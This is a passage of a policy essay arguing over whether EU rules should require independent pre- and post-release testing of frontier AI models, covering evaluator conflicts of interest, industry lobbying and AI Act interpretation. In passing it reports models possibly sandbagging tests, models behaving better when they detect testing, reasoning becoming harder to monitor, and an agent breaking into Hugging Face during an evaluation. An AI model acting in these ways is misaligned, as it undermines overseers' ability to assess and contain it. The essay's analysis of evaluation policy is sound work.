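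OpenAI's published test report on GPT-6 Astra shows how much can depend on one such choice. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, Martino Lena (2026) describes how OpenAI scored the model's refusals of dangerous requests during capability tests. A refusal could mean that the model would not help or that it could not. OpenAI assumed that the model was capable and counted refusals as successes. Another tester could have counted them as failures and reported a less dangerous model from the same answers. OpenAI took the cautious view, so the example shows that testers have discretion, not that OpenAI was biased. In the same report, OpenAI said that the model's reasoning had become harder to monitor. It released the model anyway and treated the model's good behaviour as the main safeguard.

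Critics can reply that outside testers have conflicts of interest too, and some of Soder and Oueslati's own examples support them. The two cite the scandals at Enron, Wirecard and Boeing as evidence against internal checks, but Enron and Wirecard both had outside auditors. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned millions in consulting fees from the company and ignored its misconduct, as Koivula and Tlaie (2025) recount in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*. Wirecard's auditor, EY, approved its accounts for years. Only Boeing clearly supports the argument against internal checks, because the American regulator had let Boeing's own employees do much of the safety certification of the 737 MAX.

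Koivula and Tlaie support outside assessment paid for through a common fund. AI companies would contribute perhaps 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million for each of the largest. The fund would choose and pay the assessors, who would have to rotate between companies. Under the Code, by contrast, the developer chooses its own evaluator and may pay it. The European Commission reports that when the AI Office presented its planned scoring system for evaluators at a workshop in July 2026, experts asked for clearer criteria on financial and management ties.

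Martino Lena raises a different objection, that extra experts "still grade against standards set by providers". On this view, better science will not settle what counts as harmful or as a good test. The criticism is fair when applied to the release decision, which the Code leaves to the developer, but less convincing when applied to the tests themselves. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the leading developers' own association, describes assessments in which outsiders choose their own methods to check a developer's safety conclusions. An evaluator who scored refusals differently from OpenAI would at least show that OpenAI had made a choice about how to score them.

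The conflict-of-interest argument therefore still holds, but it doesn't justify a rule that merely requires developers to hire an outside evaluator. An outside evaluator helps if its interests differ from the developer's. If a company can pick a friendly evaluator every year, the evaluator's approval adds little to the company's own assessment.

### Syringes, boilers and online platforms

EU law already requires independent assessment of many products less powerful than an AI model, including syringes and boilers. Soder and Oueslati argue that legislators require outside assessment wherever risks are high, complex or uncertain. The risks of leading AI models are all three, so these models should be independently assessed too.

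Supporters also cite the history of boiler inspection. In 1865 a steam boiler exploded at a German brewery, killing one person and injuring several. A qualified technician could have spotted the fault, but regular inspections were not yet common. More than 20 entrepreneurs then founded an inspection association, which became the first TÜV, a name that several large German testing organisations use today. Koivula and Tlaie want an equivalent for AI before the first disaster. The comparison is imperfect, because the founders acted voluntarily and a technician of the time knew what a dangerous boiler looked like.

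The claim about EU law is also too broad, because the AI Act itself lets companies assess their own high-risk systems for critical infrastructure. The syringe is a weaker example than it seems, because the notified body checks only the aspects of a plain sterile syringe, sold without a needle, that concern sterility. Sterility is narrow and measurable, unlike whether a model could help somebody cause a pandemic.

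Industry replies, in *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, that the science of AI evaluation is young and that nobody yet has well-founded criteria for deciding whether an external test is valid. That is a real difficulty, but in some sectors product law treats a lack of standards as a reason to require outside assessment. A toymaker, for example, needs a notified body when no harmonised standards cover its toy. If the lack of standards makes outside tests less reliable, it also makes the developer's own tests less reliable.

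Soder and Oueslati consider the Digital Services Act the closest precedent. This EU law requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an independent audit every year. Legislators imposed the duty on a sensitive technology, in an industry with a few dominant companies, and before an established auditing profession existed, which is a good answer to the objection that evaluators must come first. But the auditors check whether a running platform has met its legal duties and do not test new services before launch. The precedent therefore supports regular outside review after release but has little bearing on testing before it. Legislators also wrote the audit into the law itself, which they did not do for outside testing in the AI Act.

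The comparisons show that compulsory outside assessment is normal in the EU, even in a young field, but not that every leading model needs it, because EU law also lets many manufacturers assess serious risks themselves.

### What a small company can ask of its supplier

Soder and Oueslati also make an economic argument. They expect Europe to gain more from using AI in its industries than from building the largest models. Most of the companies that would use it are small, and they need to know that the model under their product is sound. A car manufacturer can make its suppliers provide certificates, but a start-up that builds on a giant American company's model has to accept the terms it is offered. If it cannot demand proof of safety, it must either do its own checks or carry the legal and reputational risk. Soder and Oueslati therefore argue that the law should require the proof on its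 behalf.

Marcus makes a similar point by comparing models to car engines. Regulators set safety standards for an engine instead of separately certifying every vehicle that contains it. Likewise, checking a model once is cheaper than checking thousands of applications built on it.

The claim that small companies have little leverage is well supported. In *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, Risto Uuk (2026) of the Future of Life Institute writes that if a company complains to the Commission about its model supplier, the supplier could respond by worsening its access, raising its prices or ending the service. Uuk asks the Commission to keep complainants' identities confidential. A company that is afraid to complain is unlikely to insist on seeing test results.

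But mandatory testing may not give such companies what they need. Signatories have to publish only summaries of their Model Reports, and only where that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. The tests also cover the wrong things for most buyers. A company building an accounting assistant wants to know how often the model invents figures or reveals a client's data, which a test for help with biological weapons does not measure.

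This objection is largely right about the argument as it stands. Supporters could answer part of it by requiring evaluators to publish more, and Partnership on AI has asked for guidance on what developers should make public. A good result on systemic risks would still have some commercial value, because it makes the authorities less likely to suddenly order the supplier to withdraw a model that the buyer's product depends on.

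Küsters adds that limits on outside audits favour dominant developers, which can more easily do the work in-house. Soder and Oueslati agree that small developers need outside specialists in any case, and expect a bigger market to lower the price. Whether the price falls depends on how many evaluators enter that market.

### Creating demand for evaluators

An evaluation company has to hire specialists, build secure facilities and develop tests before it earns anything. It will invest only if it expects customers, and it can't depend on developers that are free to refuse each time. Soder and Oueslati conclude that a legal duty should come before a mature market, because the duty would allow the market to grow. The four-week search protects developers in the meantime.

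Events in 2026 showed that voluntary testing arrangements can be unreliable. The UK government's AI Security Institute tests new models under agreements with their developers, but Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without first giving the institute access. Later that month, OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly withheld three more models from the institute, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, because the White House wanted American authorities to test them first, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. The campaigner Ed Newton-Rex called for mandatory testing and said that an institute which relies on voluntary cooperation "has no teeth", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

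In May, OpenAI offered the European Commission access to GPT-5.5 Cyber, but Anthropic had made no such offer after four or five meetings about an earlier Mythos model, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*.

The British case is less serious than it first looked. The institute had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release, and in October the UK's AI minister said that the institute was evaluating the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to The Indian Express's *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. A legal duty in the EU would make it more certain that somebody tests a model, but it would not necessarily have helped the institute, since Anthropic could have hired an American evaluator to satisfy the duty.

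Demand alone may also fail to give evaluators enough income to be independent. Many are small and rely on donations or on money from the companies they assess, which Koivula and Tlaie call unsustainable. Soder and Oueslati quote an estimate that AI assurance will be worth $276 billion a year by 2030, but that figure covers far more than tests for systemic risk. If the Code's safety chapter covers only the 5 to 15 developers its chairs expected, an evaluator that offends one would have few other potential clients.

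Soder and Oueslati anticipate part of this problem. They want the AI Office to accredit evaluators, and the EU and its member states to support the market with grants and competitions and build up government testing bodies. Uuk proposes training programmes and a public register of evaluators who have worked with the AI Office. The market-creation argument is fairly strong if this kind of support is provided. Otherwise, the search exemption could defeat the purpose of the duty, because developers who can't find an evaluator would go ahead alone, leaving potential evaluators without customers.

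### Why test both before and after release

The argument for testing before release is strongest when a company plans to publish a model's parameters. Anyone can then download a copy, retrain it to remove the safeguards and pass it on. If an evaluator finds a month later that the model gives real help with a biological weapon, the company cannot recall the copies.

A company that runs the model on its own computers can start with a few vetted customers, as the Code suggests, and withdraw the model if something goes wrong. The case for testing such a model before release is therefore weaker, although withdrawing it does not undo a cyberattack that has already happened.

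Testing after release matters because an unchanged model can become more dangerous as users connect it to new tools and attackers find new ways round its safeguards. Küsters criticised the third draft for replacing regular reassessments with occasional ones, arguing that risks can arise unexpectedly. Partnership on AI wants more detailed rules on external evaluation before and after release, and stronger legal protection for evaluators.

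Early tests can also be wrong. When the evaluation organisation METR made a preliminary assessment of OpenAI's o3 in 2025, it warned that the model could have deliberately underperformed without METR noticing, and that it had limited information for interpreting the results. Uuk cites this as a reason for deeper access, but it is also a reason to treat a good pre-release result as provisional.

Even testing before and after release leaves a gap. Papadatos pointed out in AI Frontiers that the Code does not cover a model used solely for a company's own research, although such a model could be a significant source of loss-of-control risk. In July 2026, while OpenAI was running a cybersecurity evaluation, an agent running on two of its models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*).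 When testing can itself cause harm, an outside evaluator brought in shortly before release may be too late to prevent it.

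## The case for self-assessment checked by the regulator

Most opposition to compulsory outside testing came from technology companies and their trade associations while the Code of Practice was still a draft. They wanted developers to test their own models, report the results to the AI Office, and decide for themselves whether to bring in outside testers.

Microsoft's *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice* is the most detailed paper on this side. The German parliament's lobby register (*Detailansicht des Registereintrags*, 2025) records that the company's German subsidiary sent it to the economics ministry on 8 April 2025. eco, an association of about 1,000 internet companies, had made a shorter version of the case eleven days earlier in its *Positionpaper on the third draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). CCIA Europe, a lobby group for technology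 companies, had objected in December 2024 in *EU's GPAI Code*. Kroet's *Industry flags 'serious concerns' with latest draft of EU AI code* quotes the policy director of a third group, DOT Europe, who opposed compulsory assessment both before and after release. All four complained that the Code went further than the AI Act, but Microsoft and eco also argued that compulsory outside testing was a bad idea in itself.

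European industry did not necessarily share this view. In an open letter, *A Code of Practice that works for Europe*, national digital associations asked for a "proportionate" Code and complained about heavy reporting duties. They did not mention outside testing. Agence Europe's *Several European digital lobbies warn of administrative burden* counted twelve signatories, but a copy published by the Czech Confederation of Industry lists fifteen.

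### Who knows the model best

eco argued that developers have the expertise to evaluate their models themselves, and that they want to keep the risks low anyway. EU product law offers some support, because the preamble to its 2008 template gives the manufacturer's knowledge of the product as the reason for preferring self-assessment.

That reasoning fits AI models quite well. A developer's staff have seen the training data, the earlier versions and the safeguards that failed, and they have tested the model throughout its development. An outsider who arrives a few weeks before release has to learn much of this from documents that the developer selects. A developer that is the only assessor of its model also cannot blame anyone else for a mistake.

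But product law rules out self-assessment for dangerous products such as pacemakers, and allows it for toys only if the maker has followed harmonised standards. Microsoft describes standards for evaluating AI models as "nascent" in its own paper, so a developer could not meet the condition that applies to toymakers. The AI Act is a better precedent for eco's side because it lets companies assess most high-risk systems themselves even without finished standards, though that shows only that legislators sometimes accept self-assessment for serious risks.

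Outside testing would not take responsibility away from the developer either, because the Code leaves the release decision to the developer.

Developers can also know a model well without knowing how dangerous it is. An engineer who understands exactly how a model was trained may still be unable to judge whether its advice on growing a virus would work in a laboratory. Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, has since made a similar point. In ITPro's *Microsoft joins competitors in handing over AI models for advanced testing*, she says that testing for national security risks depends on expertise "uniquely held" by institutions such as Britain's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, CAISI. Her remark supports testing by government institutes more than by private evaluators, but it is hard to reconcile with eco's claim that developers already have the expertise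 they need.

The claim about self-interest is partly true, because a developer whose model causes serious harm can lose customers and face lawsuits. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that OpenAI faces a class action over the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, and that Anthropic warned potential investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims".

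But a developer does not suffer all the harm from a disaster, and it may lose business if a competitor releases first. Duball also recounts a New York Times report that OpenAI ignored staff warnings about model cybersecurity months before the break-in. According to company emails, executives pushed for faster testing, which went ahead without adequate security checks. An outside evaluator might not have prevented the break-in, but if the report is accurate, the episode shows that in-house expertise protects the public only when managers listen to it.

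### Trade secrets and stolen models

The third draft of the Code would have given outside evaluators extensive insight into a model and how it works, which eco warned could expose trade secrets and make the model less secure. CCIA Europe had raised the same concerns about the second draft in December 2024 but did not specify which measures it meant.

A rival would like to know how a developer designed its model, what data it used and how it trained the model to reason. An evaluator who works for several companies could pass that knowledge from one to another, even unintentionally.

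Model theft could do far more damage. A criminal who copied a model's parameters could run it without the developer's filters, and one who stole an evaluator's login could use a helpful-only version. Testing meant to reduce the risk of a cyberattack could make one easier, because each organisation with access gives attackers another possible way in, and a small non-profit may have weaker defences than a large AI company.

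Microsoft asked the drafters to put less emphasis on "white- or grey-box access" (full or partial access to a model's inner workings). But evaluators can do a lot without taking the parameters away, because the developer can keep the model on its own computers and let them work on its premises. The final Code allows such arrangements and sets security and confidentiality conditions for evaluators.

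Some developers have since decided that the risk is manageable. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that Anthropic is giving evaluators from the consulting firm Accenture access similar to its own employees', and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, is interested in a similar arrangement. The claim that outsiders cannot safely see a model's internals is hard to defend if a leading developer gives them this access.

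Anthropic chose Accenture and agreed the terms with it, so their arrangement does not settle the security question for every kind of access. The security argument is stronger for the free access that the Code requires after release, which includes a version with the fewest safeguards. Each additional tester adds some risk and may have a smaller security budget than a consulting firm. But this argument supports strict vetting of testers for that version, which the Code permits, more than it supports keeping all outsiders away.

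### Whether a mandate would fix poor methods in place

Microsoft argued that the science of evaluating models was too young for compulsory outside tests, and that rules written too early could entrench the wrong practices. The third draft, for instance, included a PhD as an example of the qualifications a developer's own evaluation team should have. Microsoft objected that nobody had shown that such credentials improved evaluations, and warned against similar norms for outside evaluators. Such a rule might exclude skilled hackers without degrees and favour academics with no hacking experience.

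Researchers outside the industry share some of these doubts about the science. Alex Mallen of the non-profit Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to ensure that test results reflect how a model behaves in other settings. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, said that nobody had worked out how to effectively evaluate even the simplest form of AI, and that results vary more when testers evaluate several interacting models instead of one. Models may also detect a test and behave better during it. Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that "we are losing the ability to evaluate them" when they believe nobody is watching.

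Testing the model alone may be the wrong approach for some risks. Microsoft and eco both argued that manipulation depends largely on the finished product, such as a companion app that remembers its users and sends them messages. An outsider who tests only the model could miss the features that make the app persuasive. The drafters nevertheless kept harmful manipulation among the four risks that every signatory must examine.

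All these problems affect a developer's own tests too. An outside test can be more useful when methods are unreliable, because two teams working separately can learn how much their results depend on the choices they made. If they disagree about whether a model could help with a cyberattack, the AI Office knows it should not rely on either result alone.

A duty to involve outsiders also does not have to prescribe how they work. The final Code requires evaluators to have expertise and experience but does not specify how they must have gained them, and it asks for state-of-the-art methods, which can change as the science improves. Microsoft's criticism would apply much more strongly to a rule that fixed particular benchmarks or credentials.

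The more serious danger is that officials and customers may trust a favourable outside report more than the developer's own, even if the evaluator used equally weak tests. In Rubio-Licht's *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (2026), Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American non-profit, calls outside evaluation a critical part of AI safety, but warns that it could become "a checkbox exercise" without measurement standards and an obligation to fix what evaluators find. This is a good reason not to treat an outside test as proof of safety, but officials can still learn from the results. Mallen, despite his doubts, thought that tests had provided fairly strong evidence that current models do not cheat on tasks in pursuit of long-term goals.

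### Where safety staff should spend their time

Microsoft also argued that compulsory outside assessment would use up "limited risk management resources" without a clear benefit. For an outside test, the developer's engineers have to prepare a secure version of the model, explain how it works, fix technical problems and respond to the results. They might otherwise be strengthening filters or investigating suspicious activity by users.

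This argument is strongest for a model that differs little from one already tested. If outsiders have just spent four weeks testing a model's knowledge of biology, and its successor's is no greater, the developer will probably learn less from a second evaluation than from four weeks of work on the successor's safeguards. The final Code responds to this concern by exempting similarly safe or safer models.

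The argument is weaker for a model with substantially greater abilities, because the developer has to test such a model thoroughly in any case and has therefore already done part of the preparation. Microsoft did not estimate how many hours an outside test would take or name any safety work that would suffer, so nobody can tell whether a test would occupy a few engineers for a month or seriously harm the company's safety programme. The benefit of outside testing is just as important, and it depends on how often outsiders find something that the developer missed.

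### Bug bounties, borrowed experts and a file for the regulator

Neither Microsoft nor eco set out a complete alternative, but their papers and the AI Act together suggest one:

1. The developer tests its model to a stated standard throughout development, and adds safeguards where it finds a risk.
2. It brings in outsiders where it thinks they would help. They might contribute to tests that its own staff run, or report flaws in return for a reward, known as a bug bounty.
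3. It sends the AI Office a report on the risks, tests and safeguards when it releases the model.
4. The AI Office reads the report and can demand more documents, test the model itself or request changes if the report or an incident gives it cause for concern.

Some of this is already normal practice. OpenAI's *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026) describes extensive testing before release, published reports on major models, and a network of outside experts who take part in red-teaming.

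Under self-assessment, Halden's own staff would run the cyber tests on the fictional Halden 2, which is better at hacking than its predecessor but no better at biology. They might use attack scenarios written by an outside security researcher. Microsoft's proposal would not even encourage an independent evaluation unless Halden lacked the expertise to assess the risk itself. A company with a capable cyber team would not meet that condition, however dangerous its model had become. Halden could release the model once it was satisfied with its filters, and the AI Office would learn the details from the report.

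This would be quicker and would give outsiders fewer copies of sensitive material. Borrowed experts could also fill gaps in the developer's knowledge. For instance, a virologist might notice that a test on growing viruses leaves out the most difficult step. But the developer would still choose which suggestions to use, run the tests and interpret the scores, so the virologist's help would do little to reduce the developer's conflict of interest.

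Bug bounties are good at finding ways past the safeguards of a model that people can already use, but they are less suited to measuring what the model could do without safeguards, since bounty hunters usually work with the protected version. A developer could invite them to test a less protected version, but would then face the security problem that eco wanted to avoid.

Voluntary testing also lets the developer set the terms. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' abilities in biology, five business days with its Astra model before release. In a public disclosure quoted by NPR, SecureBio said it had narrowed its assessment and still received only four. According to a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. SecureBio could only accept the schedule or decline the work, whereas outside evaluators with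 a legal right to adequate time could object to it.

Self-assessment checked by the regulator also depends on a full and honest file from each company, and the companies wanted to cut parts of it. Microsoft asked the drafters to make reports of "near-misses" voluntary, arguing that the term was unclear and that the AI Act covers only confirmed incidents. A near-miss might be a cyberattack that failed only because the target had unusually good defences. A regulator that waits for a reason to intervene needs to hear about such events, because otherwise its first warning may be a successful attack.

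Microsoft had a better case against another report, due about four weeks after a developer first notified the authorities of a model. The developer would often have had to describe the model's risks before it finished training the model. Microsoft accepted that the AI Office should receive a report on risks and safeguards at release, when the developer knows much more about the model.

### How the companies' positions changed

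CCIA Europe warned in 2024 that developers might refuse to sign the Code unless it was greatly improved. *How to Finalise the GPAI Code*, a later post on its blog, the Disruptive Competition Project, added that strict terms would put signatories at a disadvantage to companies that stayed out. Most of the leading American developers signed anyway, although the final text had added the exemption for similarly safe or safer models. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said in July 2025 that the company would probably sign (CIO Insider, *Microsoft to Sign the EU's Code of Practice to Assist Businesses*, 2025), and it did.

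Microsoft has since moved further from its 2025 paper. Bloomberg's *Microsoft President Backs Deployment of AI Safety Evaluators* (2026) reports that Smith supported independent evaluators in September 2026. ITPro's *Right now, your washing machine is subject to more safety rules* reports that in an October interview he called for independent government bodies to evaluate new AI technology. A Romanian report on the same interview, Știrile ProTV's *Șeful Microsoft, declarație surprinzătoare despre IA*, says he wanted rules on which situations require independent approval before launch. Such approval would be stricter than anything in the Code, because an evaluator could block a release, but it would not necessarily apply to every leading model. Smith also wanted Britain to lead on AI safety rules, and considered it an advantage that Washington views London differently from Brussels.

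OpenAI, which had endorsed the EU Code, began calling for binding rules in the United States before the September pledges. In June 2026 it published *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI*, a plan for a federal framework. Lehane (2026), OpenAI's head of global affairs, explains in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that the plan includes common requirements for testing and independent assessment. He also endorsed four Californian bills, two of them on independent assessors and AI auditors. He said OpenAI had not previously supported some of the four but had reconsidered because of the recent jump in AI capabilities. OpenAI prefers a federal duty, with consistent standards for assessors' qualifications, security and access to sensitive information. It therefore wants the rules to address the secrecy and security concerns that eco had cited as reasons against a duty.

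Meta, which refused to sign the EU Code, joined Anthropic, Google, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI in making a set of commitments at the White House on 29 September 2026. Microsoft was not among them. NPR reports that the six companies promised to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess their safety practices. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) gives 31 December as the deadline for hiring the auditors.

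The pledge is weaker than a duty to test every leading model. President Trump called it "morally binding", and Duball reports that the White House announced no means of enforcing it. A company could also fulfil it by having an auditor review its procedures without testing any model. In EU product law, such a review would resemble an audit of a manufacturer's quality system more than an examination of its product.

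The companies can therefore support outside evaluation in Washington and still oppose the version the EU might impose. But they have promised to admit outsiders, so they can no longer easily argue that secrecy or the value of their staff's time rules it out. Their promise does not resolve the doubts about how accurate the evaluation methods are.

The trade associations' papers date from before this change. Microsoft was a member of both eco and Bitkom, the German digital association, when it filed its own paper in April 2025. When the final Code appeared that July, Bitkom (2025) welcomed it as simpler than the early drafts but still wanted changes to the Code's testing duties, which Bitkom considered extensive and vaguely worded.

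## Whether the AI Act lets the Code require outside testing

Industry also objected on legal grounds. Microsoft, eco and CCIA Europe argued that the AI Act does not oblige developers to use outside testers, so the Code of Practice should not do so either. That does not necessarily follow, because the Code, unlike the Act, applies only to providers that sign it. Its drafters may therefore have been free to include a requirement that legislators left out of the Act.

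### "Internal or independent external testing"

Article 55(1)(a) requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate their models, and Article 55(1)(b) requires them to assess and mitigate the risks. Neither point specifies who does the work. The dispute is mostly about Recital 114, one of the numbered explanations that precede the Act's articles. According to this recital, providers should carry out adversarial testing "also, as appropriate, through internal or independent external testing".

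In *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, Microsoft read these words as explicitly allowing the provider to choose. It asked the drafters to make outside assessment optional both before and after release.

The word "or" in the Act supports Microsoft's position. In October 2023, a few weeks before negotiators agreed on the Act, the G7 countries published a voluntary code of conduct for AI developers that calls for "diverse internal and independent external testing measures". The EU's legislators used almost the same phrase, but with "or" in place of "and".

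"As appropriate" is less helpful to Microsoft, because the recital does not leave it to the provider to decide what is appropriate. If a proper test of a model's knowledge of nuclear weapons depended on classified information that the developer is not allowed to see, internal testing alone would be inappropriate, whatever the developer preferred. The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) took roughly this view. It listed the situations in which a signatory would need outside assessors, and described the result as in line with its drafters' interpretation of Recital 114.

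The AI Office has since relied on a different provision, Article 55(1)(b), which the European Commission cited in October 2026 as the basis for involving external evaluators. Point (b) is convenient because the recital's phrase "internal or independent external" concerns model evaluation, which falls under point (a). But point (b) does not mention evaluators either, and a provider could in principle assess and mitigate risks well with its own staff. The Commission's interpretation therefore goes further than the article's wording.

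### What a recital can and cannot do

EU legislators must give reasons for the laws they adopt, which they do in the recitals. The EU's Court of Justice held in *Casa Fleischhandels* (1989) that a recital may help interpret a legal rule but cannot itself be one. In *Nilsson* (1998), it added that a preamble has no binding force and that nobody can rely on it to depart from the actual provisions. Later judgments also rule out using a recital to interpret a provision in a way that clearly contradicts the provision's wording.

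Recital 114 therefore cannot oblige a company to hire an outside evaluator, or entitle it to refuse one if Article 55 turns out to require it. But it can help a court interpret Article 55, because the article does not specify who should do the testing.

Used that way, the recital counts against both simple answers. The words "internal or" would have no effect if every provider always needed an outside tester, and "as appropriate" would have very little if a provider could always refuse one. The reading that gives all the words some effect is that internal testing is enough in some cases but not in others, and that the AI Office can question the provider's judgement about which case applies.

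### What a code may contain

Article 56 requires the AI Office to encourage and facilitate codes of practice that cover at least the duties in Articles 53 and 55. For systemic risks, a code should include the "measures, procedures and modalities" for assessing and managing them, and these must be proportionate to the risks. "Modalities" means ways of doing something, so the word easily covers a rule about who carries out a test.

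The article also requires the AI Office to take international approaches into account. *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2024) lists the G7 code of conduct among its sources. The G7 code calls for both internal and external testing, so the drafters had a precedent for outside testing.

Any useful code has to add detail that is missing from the Act. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls the Act relatively vague about how providers should meet their duties, and notes that it is unclear what "assess and mitigate" means in practice. The Code requires other things that the Act does not, such as five random samples from each test. If the drafters could include only what the Act states, they would have to remove most of the Safety and Security chapter.

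Industry could answer that specifying sample sizes adds detail to an existing duty, whereas requiring companies to bring in another organisation creates a new one. This argument has some merit, because an outside test involves contracts, access and confidential information that an internal test does not. But the distinction matters much less for the Code, because companies are free to reject it.

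The Code's chairs called it "a voluntary tool" in their statement on the Future of Life Institute's website, and wrote that the chapter specifies "a way of complying" with some of the Act's duties. According to the preamble of the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2025), signatories would have to sign any update separately, so signing one version does not bind them to later ones.

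The Commission also cannot fine a signatory solely for breaking the Code, for example by skipping an outside evaluation without an exemption. It has to show that the company infringed the Act, although it must take commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine.

### Pressure on companies that stay out

When a company that has not signed the Code explains how it meets Article 55, officials will probably compare its methods with the Code, because it is the most detailed description of adequate risk management that the Commission has approved. If the company has used no outside testers, officials are likely to ask why.

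Pressure to use outside testers may grow as more developers do so. Article 55(1)(a) requires evaluation with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". If almost every leading developer has outsiders test its models' most dangerous capabilities, the AI Office could argue that outside testing has become part of the state of the art. A company could reply that protocols and tools are testing methods, which its own staff can apply as well as anyone.

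Companies therefore have some reason to complain that the Code is less voluntary than it looks. But EU product law has long put similar pressure on manufacturers that depart from harmonised standards. The third draft's preamble describes the Code as a possible bridge until a harmonised standard for these models exists. For now, signatories get less than manufacturers that follow a harmonised standard, because the Code doesn't give them a presumption of conformity.

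### What legislators turned down in 2023

CCIA Europe made a stronger claim when the second draft appeared in December 2024. It said that the EU's co-legislators, the Parliament and the Council of member states' governments, had "explicitly rejected" mandatory third-party assessment while negotiating the Act. If that were right, the drafters would have been using the Code to bring back a requirement that elected legislators had refused. CCIA Europe did not cite a vote or a document, but its claim can be checked against the successive proposals from 2023.

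The Parliament's negotiating position, adopted on 14 June 2023, covered "foundation models", roughly what the Act now calls general-purpose models. It would have required their providers to identify and reduce foreseeable risks by appropriate methods, "such as with the involvement of independent experts". The experts were only an example of such a method, so the text did not strictly require them.

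In October 2023, Spain, which then chaired the Council, proposed stricter rules for a top tier of "very capable" foundation models, including red-teaming by external testers before release. This proposal came closest to making outside testing compulsory.

France, Germany and Italy opposed the tiered approach in a joint paper in November. They wanted "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" for foundation models. Developers would publish information about each model, but the plan did not require outside testing and, at first, included no sanctions for breaking the code.

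In the compromise of December 2023, the Parliament and Spain got binding duties for the most capable models, with fines for breaches, while the three governments got a code as the main means of working out the details. What is now Article 55 kept the duty to conduct adversarial testing, without specifying who should conduct it. Outside testing remained only as one of two options in the recital.

CCIA Europe was therefore right that legislators had considered compulsory outside testing and left it out of the Act. But the phrase "explicitly rejected" overstates what these texts show. No article excludes outside testing, and the recital mentions it in positive terms. The final negotiations were private, so the texts show what changed but not why. Negotiators may have rejected the idea, or left it to the code because they could not agree. The second explanation fits the final text at least as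 well, given how much else they left to the code.

The association also overstated the second draft's requirements, since the draft required outside assessment only for some risks. It said legislators had also rejected treating smaller and larger developers differently. But they had adopted that idea at least for reporting commitments, which Article 56(5) of the Act requires a code to adapt to differences in size and capacity between companies.

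Even a clear rejection would not decide whether the Code is lawful, because companies can still voluntarily accept a duty that legislators declined to impose on all of them. A rejection would do much more to weaken the AI Office's position in a dispute with a company that had not signed the Code, because a court might hesitate to find in Article 55 a duty that legislators had deliberately removed.

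### Four versions of the requirement

The drafters changed the rules on outside testing in every version of the Code. The notes they published with the second and third drafts explain many of the changes and describe the kind of feedback that prompted them.

| Version | Outside work before release | Main ways to avoid it | Outside work after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | "Sufficient" expert testing, for example by the AI Office | None stated | Meaningful independent testing, "as appropriate" |
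| Second draft, December 2024 | Relevant parts of the risk assessment, for some risks | Show that the model adds no risk and that the company has the expertise; or find no qualified assessor | Exploratory assessment, with "non-restrictive" access |
| Third draft, March 2025 | A risk assessment, including tests, for every identified risk | Show that the model is similarly safe, or safely derived from another; or find no qualified assessor | Free research access, including to less protected versions |
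| Final text, July 2025 | Tests for every identified risk | Show that the model is similarly safe; or find no qualified evaluator | Free access, including to chains of thought, unless the model is similarly safe |

Under the first draft, outsiders might test the model, review the company's evidence, or examine its safety framework and its report on the model. The chairs had not settled when outside assessment before release would be appropriate, and asked when it would be "counterproductive or unnecessary". The later exemption for similarly safe models also began in this draft, where the chairs wrote in an introductory paragraph that there was less need for comprehensive measures if a new model would have the same capabilities as models already in safe use.

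The survey on this draft received 354 responses. According to the notes in the second draft, some respondents wanted stricter requirements for outside testing and others wanted the commitment to be entirely voluntary. Developers pointed out that there were few mature evaluators. They also feared that outside assessment would become a de facto system of approval before release.

The drafters compromised with the developers. A signatory would need outside assessors for a given risk only if it could not show that its model added no risk beyond that of models already on the EU market, or if it lacked the expertise or information to assess the risk itself. The drafters also clarified that a company could disagree with its assessors, as long as it recorded the disagreement in its report.

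In the second draft, either added risk or missing expertise was enough to require an outside assessment. In its paper of April 2025, Microsoft wanted the Code only to encourage one, and only when two similar conditions both applied.

By then, the third draft had moved in the opposite direction. It covered every systemic risk that the signatory identified, and a company could no longer avoid outside testing by citing its own expertise and evidence that, by some looser standard, the model added no risk. The model had to meet criteria for similar safety, such as scoring no higher than the earlier model and having no additional capabilities. Gaia Marcus of the Ada Lovelace Institute therefore welcomed the draft as harder to escape.

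The same draft made several concessions to developers. The duty would not apply until November 2025, because respondents still doubted that there were enough evaluators. Signatories could reject an evaluator that refused to protect trade secrets, even if no other was available. Some respondents had objected to the second draft naming the AI Office as a possible assessor, so the drafters stressed that companies could choose their own assessors. After release, access to the model over the internet would be enough, replacing the "non-restrictive" access that had worried respondents.

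Neither side was satisfied. Interface's *Position Statement* (2025) called stringent third-party assessment vital and described compulsory assessment before release as "fiercely contested". According to the law firm Slaughter and May, industry bodies found the external risk assessments "burdensome".

The final text has no notes on who asked for what, so it is harder to trace the last changes to particular groups. Several of them favoured developers:

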